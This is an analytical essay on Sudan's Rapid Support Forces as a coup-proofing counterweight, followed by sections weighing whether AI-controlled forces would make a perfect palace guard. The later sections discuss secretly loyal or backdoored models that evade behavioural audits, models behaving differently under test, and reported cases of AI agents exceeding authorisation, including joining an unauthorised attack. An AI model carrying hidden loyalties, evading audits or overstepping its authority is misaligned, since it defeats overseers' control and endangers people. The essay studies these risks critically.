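In January 2017 parliament took up a law meant to bring the RSF under the army. According to Small Arms Survey, a research institute in Geneva, the wording made the RSF an "autonomous" force under both the army and the supreme commander, who was Bashir. Some officers objected to the ambiguity, but Hemedti welcomed it. A decree moved the RSF from the intelligence service's control to the direct control of the presidency, in 2016 by one account and 2017 by another. Small Arms Survey warned in April 2017 that the RSF might become a praetorian guard. It also reported that army officials had been saying since 2013 that the force could turn on the government.

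### What Bashir gained from an outsider

Sudan's senior officers came mostly from a few ethnic groups along the Nile. Hemedti came from a camel-herding clan with roots in Chad and had once owned a furniture store. Many in Khartoum saw him as an uneducated militia leader, or even a foreigner. That would have made it hard for officers planning a coup to approach him, or for him to recruit them. He also depended on Bashir for his position in the capital.

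Bashir had to worry about NISS as well as the army, because it had grown powerful too. Drawing on more than 100 interviews, many with army officers, Verhoeven (2023) writes in *Surviving revolution and democratisation* that Bashir encouraged the RSF as a counterweight to both. With three forces, he could hope to use two against the third, much as Hafez al-Assad did in Syria. The RSF also did the worst of the fighting in Darfur, which let the army avoid some of the blame.

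But kinship with Hemedti, not Bashir, held the RSF together. Nearly all its first leaders were Hemedti's relatives, so Bashir's fall would hurt them only if it also hurt Hemedti.

### Gold, Yemen and recruits

Prospectors found gold in Darfur in 2012, and Arab militias soon took over the richest area, Jebel Amer. Hemedti's main rival, the Janjaweed leader Musa Hilal, controlled part of it. *Ominous Threats Descending On Darfur* (Baldo, 2017) reported that about 10,000 RSF fighters arrived in the regional capital, El Fasher, in 400 vehicles in October 2017. Their official task was to collect weapons. Hemedti's men captured Hilal the following month, and Hemedti took over the mines.

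Craze and Makawi think that writers have exaggerated the importance of gold to the RSF. UN experts estimated that mining brought Darfur's Arab militias $123 million a year between 2010 and 2014. Craze and Makawi consider this too high, and say that the later income from Hemedti's mines went to his family's company rather than to the RSF. The UN Panel of Experts on Sudan considered gold more important, reporting in January 2024 that the RSF had invested the proceeds from gold in a network of up to 50 companies. The two accounts may differ less than they seem to, because Hemedti's family ran both the company and the RSF.

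Fighting abroad probably paid better. From 2015, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) hired Sudanese soldiers for their war against the Houthi movement in Yemen. An RSF soldier earned $22,000 for six months there and about $10,000 more on his return. For 5,000 men, the six months' pay alone would come to $110 million. The money attracted recruits from across Sudan and from Chad. RSF soldiers also came home with combat experience and Saudi weapons, while the army's contingent had stayed near the Saudi border and seen no combat.

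The war in Yemen also introduced Hemedti to the Emirati government, which became his main foreign patron. General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, who commanded the army's contingent, courted the Emiratis too. Army commanders warned Bashir that the RSF was turning into a "state within the state", but he took no interest.

The RSF quickly grew into a parallel army by any estimate of its size, although the later estimates are very uncertain. It had 5,000 to 6,000 men in 2014 and between 10,000 and 20,000 by late 2016. In March 2023 the newspaper Dawn reported estimates of up to 100,000. Others put it at around 70,000 that month, which Craze and Makawi think is too low, while RSF members claimed 300,000.

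The Sudanese state paid for much of this growth, covering the RSF's wages and supplying instructors. About 500 army officers still held posts in the RSF's command structure when the war began. Foreign money weakened Bashir's main leverage over Hemedti, the threat to cut the RSF's pay.

### The guard helps to remove the ruler

Mass protests against Bashir began in December 2018, and in April 2019 demonstrators began a sit-in outside army headquarters in Khartoum. Hemedti and the head of NISS, Salah Gosh, concluded that Bashir was finished and looked for a place in whatever followed. Verhoeven argues that the generals then joined them because they feared being left behind. When Bashir ordered a militia to clear the sit-in, senior army commanders physically stopped it from deploying. The armed forces removed him on 11 April.

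Bashir's three forces had failed to check one another because the protests gave all of them the same reason to abandon him. The RSF's size probably made it easier for Hemedti to do so. The army could not have disbanded the RSF without a major fight, so he had less need than most guard commanders to trust a new government's promises.

The new military council even gave Hemedti more freedom. It scrapped a legal provision that put the RSF under the army's joint chief of staff, leaving the force answerable only to the presidency, which had been vacant since Bashir's fall. That August Hemedti became deputy head of the Sovereign Council, a body of soldiers and civilians under Burhan that was supposed to lead Sudan to elections.

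By then Hemedti was deeply unpopular among the protesters. On 3 June 2019 security forces, most of them from the RSF, had attacked the sit-in and reportedly killed more than 100 unarmed people. Burhan's military council had approved the dispersal. Verhoeven cites evidence that army leaders may have encouraged the RSF to attack and then withheld some of the support they had promised, so that Hemedti would take the blame. Army and NISS officers had reason to spread any story that made the RSF look worse, but this one also makes the army look treacherous.

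After the massacre, Hemedti needed Burhan's protection because a fully civilian government might have prosecuted him. Burhan in turn needed an ally against civilians who wanted to take over the army's companies. On 25 October 2021 the army, the RSF and the intelligence service arrested the prime minister, Abdalla Hamdok, and ended the transition.

The partnership did not last. Hemedti soon called the coup a mistake and moved closer to the civilian parties, some of which wanted an armed ally. Both forces recruited in Darfur, but the RSF had more success, offering community leaders cars, money and military ranks. It trained many of the new men in camps around Khartoum in 2022 and 2023. The state was still helping to finance the RSF in March 2023, when the central bank transferred $50 million to a bank that funded it.

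### Two years or ten

In December 2022 the army, the RSF and a group of civilian parties signed the Framework Agreement, under which the military would leave politics and the RSF would join the army. They left the timetable for later. The RSF wanted ten years and the army two, according to The National's *Delayed political deal in Sudan to be signed on April 6* (2023). In Jusoor Post's *Sudan security sector reform complicates political process*, a Sudanese military expert put the army's figure at three years.

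The army, police and intelligence delegations walked out of talks on the merger at the end of March 2023 because there was no timetable, The EastAfrican's *Stalemate over security sector reform stalls Sudan transition talks* reported. On 2 April the army's spokesman insisted on a timetable before any final agreement, saying "We cannot have two armies in the country," according to Sudan Tribune's *No agreement without clear schedules for RSF integration* (2023). The parties twice failed to sign the agreement and missed the 11 April deadline for naming a civilian government. They also disagreed over who would command the committee overseeing the merger, according to Africanews' *Sudan fails to meet deadline to form civilian govt* (2023).

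A compromise of five or six years may not have helped, and an invented example shows why. Suppose that control of the state is worth 1, that each side would lose 0.2 by fighting a war, and that the RSF has a 40% chance of winning one now. Fighting is then worth 0.2 to the RSF (0.4 − 0.2) and 0.4 to the army (0.6 − 0.2). Both would do better under any agreement that reliably gave the RSF between 0.2 and 0.6 of the state's power and income.

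Suppose that a quick merger would cut the RSF's chance of winning to 10%. The RSF could then gain nothing by threatening war, so the army could take back whatever it had promised. The RSF would do better to fight now, when war is worth 0.2 to it, than to merge and end up with nothing. Suppose instead that the RSF kept its own command and continued to recruit for ten years, raising its chance to 70%. War would then be worth only 0.1 to the army, and Hemedti could demand almost everything. The army would do better to fight now, when war is worth 0.4 to it.

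A timetable that kept the balance at 40% would remove the danger, but it would not be a merger, because a merger was meant to end the RSF's ability to fight separately. Neither side could credibly promise not to exploit its advantage later. This commitment problem also helps explain the quarrel over the committee, since whoever commanded it could decide which units to break up first.

Each side also had reason to fear a surprise attack, because their bases in the capital were close together and whichever moved first might capture the other's leader.

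### The fighting begins

Around 12 April 2023 the RSF moved troops near an air base at Merowe, north of Khartoum, and the army publicly warned that the move was dangerous and unauthorised. Fighting broke out in Khartoum on the morning of 15 April. The RSF said the army had surrounded one of its camps, and the army said the RSF had attacked its positions.

Matthews found that coups usually fail unless the plotters capture the ruler, and treats the RSF's attack as a failed coup in *Sudan’s Junta Chief Survived the Coup, but Can He Win the War?*. RSF fighters took the state broadcasting centre, closed bridges, shut down the airport and attacked the presidential palace, but they did not capture Burhan, who went on directing the army.

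Craze and Makawi say it is disputed who started the war, but they report that one of Hemedti's advisers was in a television studio on 16 April, ready to announce a temporary military council. This suggests that the RSF meant to take power, but it doesn't show who fired first, because the RSF could have written the announcement after the shooting began or prepared it in case the army attacked. If the RSF attacked first to remove Burhan, the attack meets Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup attempt, because Hemedti was the deputy head of the government.

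A guard of a few thousand men would probably have had to surrender after such a failure, but the RSF had bases across Sudan and could fall back on Darfur. The army had more tanks and aircraft, but these were much less of an advantage in street fighting, as Al Jazeera Centre for Studies' *The Conflict between the Sudanese Army and the RSF* pointed out.

### The war up to late 2026

The RSF held much of Khartoum until the army retook it in March 2025. On 26 October 2025 the RSF captured El Fasher, the army's last stronghold in Darfur, after besieging it for about eighteen months. Its fighters killed many civilians who were trying to flee, and a UN fact-finding mission said the killings bore the hallmarks of genocide. The RSF still held the city in early December 2026. Humanitarian groups counted fewer than 70,000 people there, down from at least 300,000 before the war, according to The Rio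 Times' *Fewer Than 70,000 Remain in El Fasher, Sudan* (2026).

The fighting then moved east into Kordofan, the region between Darfur and Khartoum. Between August and late November 2026, the army and its allies retook more than 97% of North Kordofan and began besieging Al Nuhud, a trading city further west, according to ABC Color's *Kordofán, la llave con la que el Ejército sudanés cerca Darfur* (2026). Many RSF commanders had changed sides, though there are no official figures. Hendawi's *Sudan war grinds on with RSF seeking to stretch SAF's resources thin* (2026) described the army's advance as slow and reported that the RSF was gaining ground in the south-east.

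Nobody knows how many people have died. The conflict monitor ACLED had recorded at least 59,000 deaths by April 2026, according to The New Indian Express's *A look at Sudan’s brutal civil war by the numbers*. Trew, in *What is happening in Sudan?*, cites estimates as high as 150,000, and allAfrica's *Sudan* gives a range of 40,000 to 250,000. The low figures probably miss many deaths in places observers cannot reach. The UN verified 2,230 civilian deaths for January to October 2026 and attributed nearly 73% of them to drone strikes, according to The National's *Al Burhan's forces push towards RSF stronghold* (2026).

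The UN migration agency counted 8.6 million displaced people inside Sudan in October 2026, down from a peak of about 11.6 million in January 2025, according to The Rio Times' *Sudan Fighting Pushes Families Over Border* (2026). Roughly 4.5 million more had fled abroad by April, which brings the total to about 13 million. Totals published in 2026 range from 11 million to about 14 million.

### Whether counterbalancing caused the war

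De Bruin found that counterweights make a coup attempt more likely to turn into a civil war, and Sudan looks like a clear example. But Bashir's fear of his generals is only one possible reason the Rapid Support Forces became so powerful. Bolte stresses the rebellion in Darfur. A weak government that needs militias against rebels depends on them too much to restrain them, and the militias, knowing it may get rid of them later, collect weapons and money while they can. On this view, Sudan could have ended up with a dangerous militia even if Bashir had trusted his army completely.

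That explains why the Janjaweed became powerful better than it explains why the RSF fought the army for the capital. Sudan had other large paramilitary forces before the RSF, including the Central Reserve Police, which had around 100,000 members before 2011 but did not fight the army for Khartoum. The RSF had bases in the capital, a direct line to the presidency and a single commander with his own money. Bashir had given it the bases and the direct line at least partly as protection against a coup.

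Personal rivalry alone is a weaker explanation. Burhan and Hemedti wanted the same job, but they had carried out two coups together and shared power for most of four years. Al Jazeera Centre for Studies argues that the underlying problem was that the army refused to accept a parallel army outside its control, and any two commanders would have inherited that problem. Hemedti's personal position still mattered. He would have been much harder to buy out than Rifaat al-Assad, who gave up his troops in return for money and exile, because Hemedti's relatives held the RSF's top posts and relied on it to protect their businesses.

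The failed transition best explains why the war began when it did. RUSI's *‘Eating Their Young’* blames foreign donors, international organisations and Sudanese politicians for a rushed process with little popular support. The Framework Agreement forced the generals to settle how to merge their two armies, a question they had avoided since 2019. Without its deadlines, they might have gone on sharing power for some time. D'Agoôt, in *How the Rise of the Rapid Support Forces Sparked Sudan’s Meteoric Descent*, also blames strains that the transition created. But a merger deadline could lead to war only because the RSF was already a second army.

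Public evidence suggests that foreign backing has done more to prolong the war than to start it. UN experts described RSF supply lines through Chad, Libya and South Sudan, and the UAE denied supplying weapons to either side, according to Mining Weekly's *Gold riches fuel Sudan militia’s war to rule nation, UN says*. Burhan has had support from Egypt, Iran, Turkey and Saudi Arabia, according to Africanews' *Sudan* (2026). Craze and Makawi argue that Hemedti replaced Khartoum with Abu Dhabi as his patron once the state turned against him. If he already expected Emirati help in April 2023, he would have been readier to fight, but what the Emiratis had promised him by then is not public.

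A parallel army does not always lead to war. Iran's Revolutionary Guards have existed alongside the regular army for more than forty years without fighting it. Iran's supreme leader appoints the commanders of both, and neither force has faced a deadline to merge into the other. After Bashir fell, Sudan had no separate leader over both forces. GIGA, a German research institute, notes that both were formally under Burhan as chairman of the Sovereignty Council. But Burhan also led the army, so Hemedti would have had to rely on his main rival to carry out the merger fairly.

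## Whether AI-controlled forces would be the perfect guard

Hemedti's relatives, recruits and money helped to make Sudan's Rapid Support Forces a rival army, whereas armed machines have no relatives and are not paid. In an AI-controlled force, AI systems decide when the machines move and fire, instead of soldiers. Some researchers argue that a ruler with such a force would no longer depend on his guards or his army. They consider this dangerous because he would also need the rest of the population less.

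### The argument step by step

Their claims combine into an argument that machines would be the most complete protection against a coup:

1. Rulers depend on armed people to stay in power.
2. Those people can refuse orders, desert or seize power themselves.
3. AI-controlled machines could replace them.
4. Engineers could make the machines obey one person.
5. A ruler with such a force would therefore be safe from coups.

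*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) points out that even dictators need supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings, and that these supporters can abandon or overthrow them. A dictator with an automated army and police force would not have that weakness.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how dependence on soldiers restrains governments. A government that badly mistreats the people its soldiers come from risks a coup, or soldiers who stand by while others overthrow it. Soldiers can also refuse particular orders, individually or together. Automation weakens both checks. The paper adds that AI systems, "if successfully controlled, do not form independent power bases", so the argument depends heavily on whether they can be controlled.

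Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar write in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that they don't expect military machines to obey one person by default, because there would be pressure to make them follow the law. But a head of state often formally commands the armed forces, which gives him a respectable reason to demand obedience. It is also hard to specify what a machine should do when two authorities disagree about what is legal, and a war scare could rush a badly designed system into service. In one of their scenarios, engineers train robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, so the robots carry out some illegal orders. Davidson said in Filan's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* that current American law might allow the military to program robots simply to follow the president.

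None of these writers concludes that rulers would be safe. Forethought mainly worries that AI would make coups easier, and MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that someone could take over an automated army. AI-controlled forces would be the perfect guard only for a ruler who really controls them. The idea also depends on AI far beyond today's, including robots that can fully replace soldiers.

### What machines would do better

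A human guard may stop resisting once a coup looks likely to succeed, as the officer in the earlier invented example did. Plotters announce victory on the radio partly to make guards give up sooner. The broadcast would have no effect on a machine with orders to hold a gate, since it has no career to protect. Guards in Damascus abandoned their posts in December 2024, whereas machines would have kept firing until they ran out of power or ammunition, or until someone switched them off.

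Plotters also couldn't recruit machines the way they recruit people. Ghana's police joined the 1966 coup after army officers brought some police leaders into the plot. To gain control of drones, plotters would have to approach the people who program and repair them, or break into their software.

A guard commander can seize power only if his men follow him, as General Tiani's did in Niger in 2023. Machines wouldn't feel attached to a commander who had led them in battle, and a ruler might not need a commander at all. Their obedience also wouldn't have to fade over time. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a regime could save a perfectly loyal AI model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. Iran uses clerics and several intelligence services to watch for weakening loyalty among its Revolutionary Guards. Copying could make much of that work unnecessary if the original model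 was as loyal as the ruler believed.

An AI-controlled guard might not have to be large. Davidson told Filan that a coup could succeed if 10% of a country's military machines secretly served the plotters and the other 90% did nothing in a crisis. By the same reasoning, a small force that was certain to fight could stop a coup while the rest of the army waited.

### What human guards would still do better

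When human guards fight, their resistance suggests to other commanders that people close to the ruler think he can survive, because the guards could have changed sides. A machine would fight whatever his chances were. Its gunfire would show that the plotters hadn't won yet, but would give commanders little evidence about whether they would. A machine guard would therefore delay the plotters but do less than a human guard to persuade the army to help the ruler.

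The plotters' soldiers may also find it easier to attack machines. Soldiers' reluctance to kill fellow soldiers gives human guards some protection, but few soldiers would be as reluctant to destroy a robot.

Machines would also have difficulty distinguishing rebels from loyal troops. In a coup, both sides wear the same uniforms and drive the same vehicles, and a unit may change sides during the day. Even President Moi's guards in Kenya had to send someone to ask which side the nearest troops were on. Software that recognises a tank still has no way to tell whose orders the crew is following. Loyal units could carry identification codes, but a unit that defected would take its codes with it. Machines that fired at everything approaching the palace might have destroyed the two divisions that rescued President Diem of South Vietnam in 1960.

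*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) makes a more basic objection, that "machine loyalty" is not loyalty in human terms. Authoritarian states rely on honour, sacrifice and commitment to a cause, which software can only simulate, and the paper argues that autonomous AI will eventually make such states less secure. A ruler may not care whether loyalty is sincere as long as the machines fire on his orders, but sincerity matters more when he can't give any. President Jammeh was abroad when Gambian guards defended State House in 2014, and they could work out what he would have wanted. A machine would need either good judgement or instructions written in advance for that situation.

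Even a perfectly obedient guard could protect the ruler only from attacks it was able to stop. Ground robots at the gates could not have stopped the bombers in the 1969 plot any more than the Saudi National Guard could have.

### Officers who see their replacement coming

De Bruin's findings suggest that new security forces can provoke coups, and an AI-controlled force could be especially provocative. Nkrumah's guard regiment alarmed Ghana's officers, but it was far too small to replace the whole army. Machines might be able to replace an entire army, so sergeants and privates would have as much to fear as colonels, and plotters would find it easier to recruit.

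A ruler could promise to keep his soldiers, but if machines were getting cheaper, they would have reason to doubt him, because a promise that costs him little today could be expensive to keep in ten years. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1.

A factory could deliver machines that were ready to fight, which might reduce the danger by giving officers less time to act while the new force was still weak. Forethought suggests that a head of state could abuse procurement rules to build a personal guard, and that advanced AI could make the build-up fast and secret. With today's technology, it would be harder to hide because it takes many people and a lot of time.

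Armies may also adopt the machines on their own initiative. *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (Oliverio, 2026) describes American soldiers at Fort Bragg in August 2026 testing unmanned systems that could help troops breach obstacles with less exposure to danger. The United States also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command, which will have its own personnel and career paths for officers and enlisted troops, according to *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command* (Ryan, 2026). Soldiers have little reason to resist machines that make their work safer and create new posts. But these machines belong to the regular military, so they do not act as a counterweight to it. If a ruler later moved them under his own command, officers might react as Ghana's did when Nkrumah took his guard regiment out of the army.

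### Fighting without hesitation

Many coup attempts are bloodless partly because officers on both sides would rather give up than fight for a lost cause. If the guard never gives up, the plotters have to destroy it or surrender.

Plotters who knew that AI-controlled forces would reliably resist might not attempt a coup. De Bruin found that rulers with counterweights did not face fewer attempts than other rulers, but plotters can hope that human guards will stand aside, which they could not expect of reliable machines. The most likely result seems to be fewer but bloodier coup attempts. Nobody has data on this, and total deaths could rise or fall.

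Hesitation also gives people time to discover a mistake. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, recall the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov. In September 1983 his computers showed five American nuclear missiles heading for the Soviet Union. Procedure required him to report an attack, but he declared a false alarm, and he was right. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds. Fujimoto and Benz ask whether AI systems that control dangerous weapons can leave room for this kind of disobedience and, if not, whether anyone should build such systems.

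AI-controlled palace guards could fire on the wrong people. Soldiers driving towards the capital may be plotters, mutineers who want their pay or loyal troops coming to help. A human guard who waits a few minutes may find out which. A machine that fires immediately could turn a pay dispute into a battle. Designers could make the machine wait for a person's approval, but plotters could then try to win over or capture that person.

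### Using the guard against voters and protesters

A force that protects a ruler from his generals can also help him cancel an election or clear protesters from a public square. These uses should be judged separately, because defending an elected president against a coup is usually lawful and overturning an election is not. Powell and Thyne's list of coup attempts would not show the difference, because it leaves out self-coups.

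Human forces have often refused to go along with such orders. In 1994 Revolutionary Guards units near Qazvin reportedly would not fire on rioters, and in 2019 Sudanese commanders physically stopped a militia from clearing the sit-in against President Bashir. After Jammeh lost an election in the Gambia and refused to leave, the army chief said in January 2017 that his soldiers would not fight the West African troops sent to remove Jammeh. Machines that obeyed Jammeh personally, rather than whoever lawfully held his office, would have kept defending him.

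AI could also protect a government without the use of weapons. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI surveillance could help a state predict protests and shut them down before they put any pressure on the government. Forethought adds that strikes lose their power if AI systems can do the strikers' jobs. Davidson cites a military government in Ghana that had to hand back power because so much of society was dissatisfied with it. He thinks sufficiently powerful AI might let such a government replace the people who refused to cooperate.

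An elected government that wanted only protection from coups could limit what its AI-controlled guards are able to do. Guns fixed to the palace walls can't arrest judges across the city, though they could still fire on a crowd at the gate. Engineers could also design mobile machines to refuse illegal orders, as Forethought recommends. An autocrat would have little interest in either restriction, because much of what he wants from his guards is illegal or would be under a fairer constitution.

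### What fielded weapons could do in late 2026

The International Committee of the Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) distinguishes such weapons from remotely piloted ones and from systems in which AI recommends a target but a person decides whether to fire. In most of the advanced systems in use or on trial in 2026, a person still made the important decisions.

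One exception was an attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, which draws on a New York Times investigation, reports that Russian operators launched about six drones towards a petrol station and had no radio link to them afterwards. One drone's software, running on a consumer computer that sells from $249, selected a target, most likely propane tanks of a kind it had been trained to recognise. The drone missed, hit an apartment building and killed three people.

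The same article describes several other systems, which divide the work between people and software in different ways:

| System | What software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Drones with "last-mile autonomy", used by Russia and Ukraine | Follows the target in the final seconds | Find and choose the target |
| Drone at Zaporizhzhia | Navigates and chooses the target | Choose the area and launch the drone |
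| American uncrewed jets, on trial | Flies the jet and carries out tactical instructions | Give the instructions from a crewed jet |
| Chinese swarm of more than 200 drones | Plans new flight paths when the enemy jams signals | One soldier controls the swarm |

The claim about the Chinese swarm comes from state television, and nobody has independently confirmed it. Ukraine's defence ministry said that successful AI-guided strikes rose tenfold between the start of the year and September, but that a person still decides when to use the technology.

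The number of military drones is growing quickly. The American defence department delivered more than 1,300 one-way attack drones and over 100 unmanned boats and submarines to its command for the Middle East in 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026). These weapons can destroy vehicles and buildings, but they can't do ordinary parts of a palace guard's job, such as searching a visitor, arresting an officer or holding a stairwell. People also have to launch, arm, refuel and repair them. Robots with hands might eventually do some of this work, but in 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person.

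It is unclear whether any ruler's guard has weapons that choose their own targets. Governments have good reason to keep their guards' equipment secret, and outsiders can't always tell from a drone's appearance whether it chooses its own targets, because the difference may be only in its software. Cost would not prevent a guard from having such weapons. A Ukrainian company sells a $150 module that lets an ordinary drone lock on to a target, although a person still has to choose the target. The drones that helped end the revolt in Niger in August 2026 came from Russian troops, not from the presidential guard.

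For now, international law is unlikely to stop a ruler from buying such weapons. At a conference in Geneva in November 2026, governments gave themselves two years to develop rules on autonomous weapons but did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The convention under which they met deals with armed conflict, so even binding rules might not cover a guard that fires on plotters or protesters at home.

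### How many people a ruler would still need

Sceptics can reasonably say that a guard without people is a long way off. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a former adviser in Ukraine, says that autonomous drone technology still falls short of its promise, according to Defense Daily's *Former Ukrainian Adviser Says Drones Still Lack Full Autonomy*. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, uses the example of autonomous drones to identify eight bottlenecks that slow the American military's adoption of AI. A poor dictatorship may have even more trouble adopting AI than the richest military in the world.

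Fully replacing the people a guard relies on may be impossible in principle. Someone has to write the software, supply the parts and decide what counts as an attack. AI systems might take over those jobs too, but the ruler would then have to trust systems he could not check himself.

A palace guard has an easier task than an army at war. It fights close to home, on familiar ground, and may need to hold out for only a few hours. Machines kept charged and loaded could do that without a supply line. A long war, like those in Syria and Sudan, would require fuel, spare parts and people to deliver them.

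A ruler also gains if machines replace only some of his guards. Suppose drones let 200 people do the work of 2,000. Quinlivan estimates that a community needs about seven members to supply one man of fighting age, so the ruler could recruit the smaller guard from a community of 1,400 instead of 14,000. He might fill it with relatives and people from one village, and he could pay each of them ten times as much with the same wage bill.

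However, each of those 200 people would matter more. To win over a tenth of the old guard, plotters had to recruit 200 people, any of whom might have informed on them. They would need only 20 from the new guard, and if those 20 included the technicians who maintained the drones, the plotters might be able to disable most of the force. Partial automation therefore makes it easier for a ruler to choose and reward his guards, but it also makes a bad choice more dangerous.

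## Who would control an AI-controlled guard

The argument for machine guards depends on engineers being able to make the machines obey only the ruler. Few rulers could check this for themselves. They would rely on the people who train the AI system, update it, supply its parts and protect its network, and some of those people could change whose orders it follows. Outsiders who broke into the system might be able to do the same. The ruler would still face the guardianship dilemma, but with engineers and suppliers instead of guard officers.

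### One change to every machine

Plotters have to win over human guards one at a time. Suppose each person they approach has a 5% chance of informing on them. The chance of keeping the plot secret is then practically zero if they need 200 guards, about 36% if they need 20, and 95% if they need only one engineer who can change the software on every machine. An engineer who plans the coup himself doesn't have to approach anyone.

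*Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges 2026) describes how a whole army could develop this weakness. Orders normally pass down a chain of officers, who can question an order, carry it out slowly or refuse it. As machines replace these officers, fewer people control a decisive share of the force. If only the top commander were left, an order from him, or from a hacker who had taken over his position, would reach every weapon with nobody in between to stop it.

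Torges suggests borrowing protections from nuclear weapons, where a handful of people also control overwhelming force. One is a code that proves an order is genuine, which would make it harder for plotters to impersonate the ruler. But a code can't show whether the ruler was free when he gave the order. Plotters who captured him could force him to tell the machines to stand down. Human guards might guess that he was speaking under threat. The ruler could have a second code to signal that he was a prisoner, but it would help only if he dared to use it.

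Most governments would also have to buy the AI system abroad, because only a few companies develop the most advanced ones. A foreign supplier could withhold updates, or tamper with them on its government's orders. French officers ran the guard of President M'ba of Gabon. A ruler whose guard ran on foreign software would be just as exposed to foreign interference, but might not notice it.

### Loyalties hidden in the software

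*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (2026) says that an AI model has a secret loyalty when someone has deliberately caused it to advance the interests of a particular actor, called the principal, without telling the people who operate, audit or use it. The principal could be a government, a company or a company executive. A model with a narrow loyalty takes a fixed action only in particular circumstances, while one with a broad loyalty would look for ways to help the principal in any situation and choose its own means.

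Disloyalty in a single situation would be enough to make an AI-controlled palace guard fail. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, warn that an attacker could alter an autonomous military system so that it avoided engaging certain targets. A guard altered in this way could serve perfectly for years and then let a coup succeed by holding its fire against one group.

Such a loyalty might survive inspection because testers who only watch a system's behaviour have to recreate the circumstances that reveal it. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) describes small language models trained to favour a particular politician. Behavioural audits mostly missed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew whom it favoured. Checks of the training data found suspicious examples, but Forethought points out that a company might refuse to show auditors its training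 data, and that the auditors' AI tools might be weaker than the company's.

There is much less evidence for broad loyalties. Banerjee and Aarne judged that current models lacked the intelligence, awareness of their situation and ability to act independently that such a loyalty would require. The research agenda leaves open whether anyone could build one with current methods. Lamerton and Roger's models produced text, so the experiment doesn't show that a hidden loyalty would work reliably in a robot dealing with smoke, noise and confused orders.

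The research agenda cites Grok 4, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, as its example from a deployed system. In July 2025 it turned out that Grok was consulting Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The company said this was unintended. The case shows that a system can give one person's views special weight without users being told, but it is not evidence that anyone deliberately made Grok loyal to Musk.

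Forethought considers company leaders the most likely source of secret loyalties, especially once AI systems do most of the work of building their successors. A chief executive could have one generation of systems build the loyalty into the next without any other person knowing. Human engineers are already checking less of this work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's AI model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. The company's monitoring software flags roughly 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and people read about 50.

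*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026) argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment, in which an AI system develops goals its makers did not intend. A secret loyalty is always to a particular person or group, so investigators can list the likely candidates and test whether the system favours any of them. The essay estimates about 25 high-priority candidates for the most advanced models, not counting ordinary company insiders. For a palace guard, the list might consist of a few generals and ministers, the ruler's relatives, the supplier's executives and some foreign governments. Testers would still have to simulate a convincing coup on behalf of each one.

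### Obedience in the tests of 2026

An AI-controlled guard might also disobey without being tampered with. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined an unauthorised attack. In September, according to Reuters, OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

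Other tests found similar behaviour less often. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review (2026), describes an evaluation by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute in which agents took unauthorised actions on the internet in 10 of 122 runs. The testers had given the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards. They contained the activity and found no resulting harm outside the test.

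These agents are not closely comparable to the armed machines of 2026. The drone that attacked Zaporizhzhia could navigate and choose a target, but it could not pursue a long project or coordinate with hundreds of others. A drone this limited has fewer ways to exceed its orders, although it can still hit the wrong building.

The agents that overstepped are better stand-ins for the machines imagined in the argument for a perfect guard. A guard would need similar general abilities to tell loyal troops from rebels, or to act sensibly when the ruler is out of contact. The incidents are therefore evidence against the assumption that engineers can already make such systems reliably obedient. They don't show how often an armed version would disobey, because the agents were doing different work, sometimes with safeguards removed, and engineers might test a weapon more strictly before using it.

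The agents went beyond what people had authorised, but they are not known to have changed sides, as a guard commander does by joining a plot. An AI-controlled guard that overstepped in the same way might chase fleeing plotters into a crowded street or attack a barracks that had not yet joined the coup. The ruler might then lose the army's support, even if the coup failed.

More testing may not show whether an AI-controlled guard can be trusted. Pistillo and colleagues write that standard evaluations recently failed to distinguish a company's ordinary models from models it had deliberately trained to be misaligned. AI models are also getting better at recognising tests and behaving differently in them. Human guards are hard to test too. Niger's presidential guard put down a coup attempt in 2021 but carried out a coup in 2023. However, a ruler can replace one suspect officer, whereas a fault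 in shared software would affect every machine that used it.

### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

One proposed safeguard is to build machines that refuse illegal orders, whoever gives them. A guard made up of such machines could defend a president against a coup but refuse to help him cancel an election.

The machines would need accurate information about what the law required and what was happening. Forethought notes that AI systems often have less context than people do, and that someone could feed them false information. The Moroccan rebels of 1971 falsely announced that King Hassan was dead. A machine that accepted such an announcement might start obeying the supposed successor, while one that ignored all such announcements would keep obeying whoever held the president's codes, even after the president really had died.

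Engineers could program the machines to do nothing when a court and the president disagreed about the law, but inaction can decide the outcome, as it did in Niger in 2023 when the army stood aside. Requiring orders to be legal might do little to restrain a dictator, because a ruler who can change the law by decree can make almost any order legal before he gives it.

### Several suppliers and several keys

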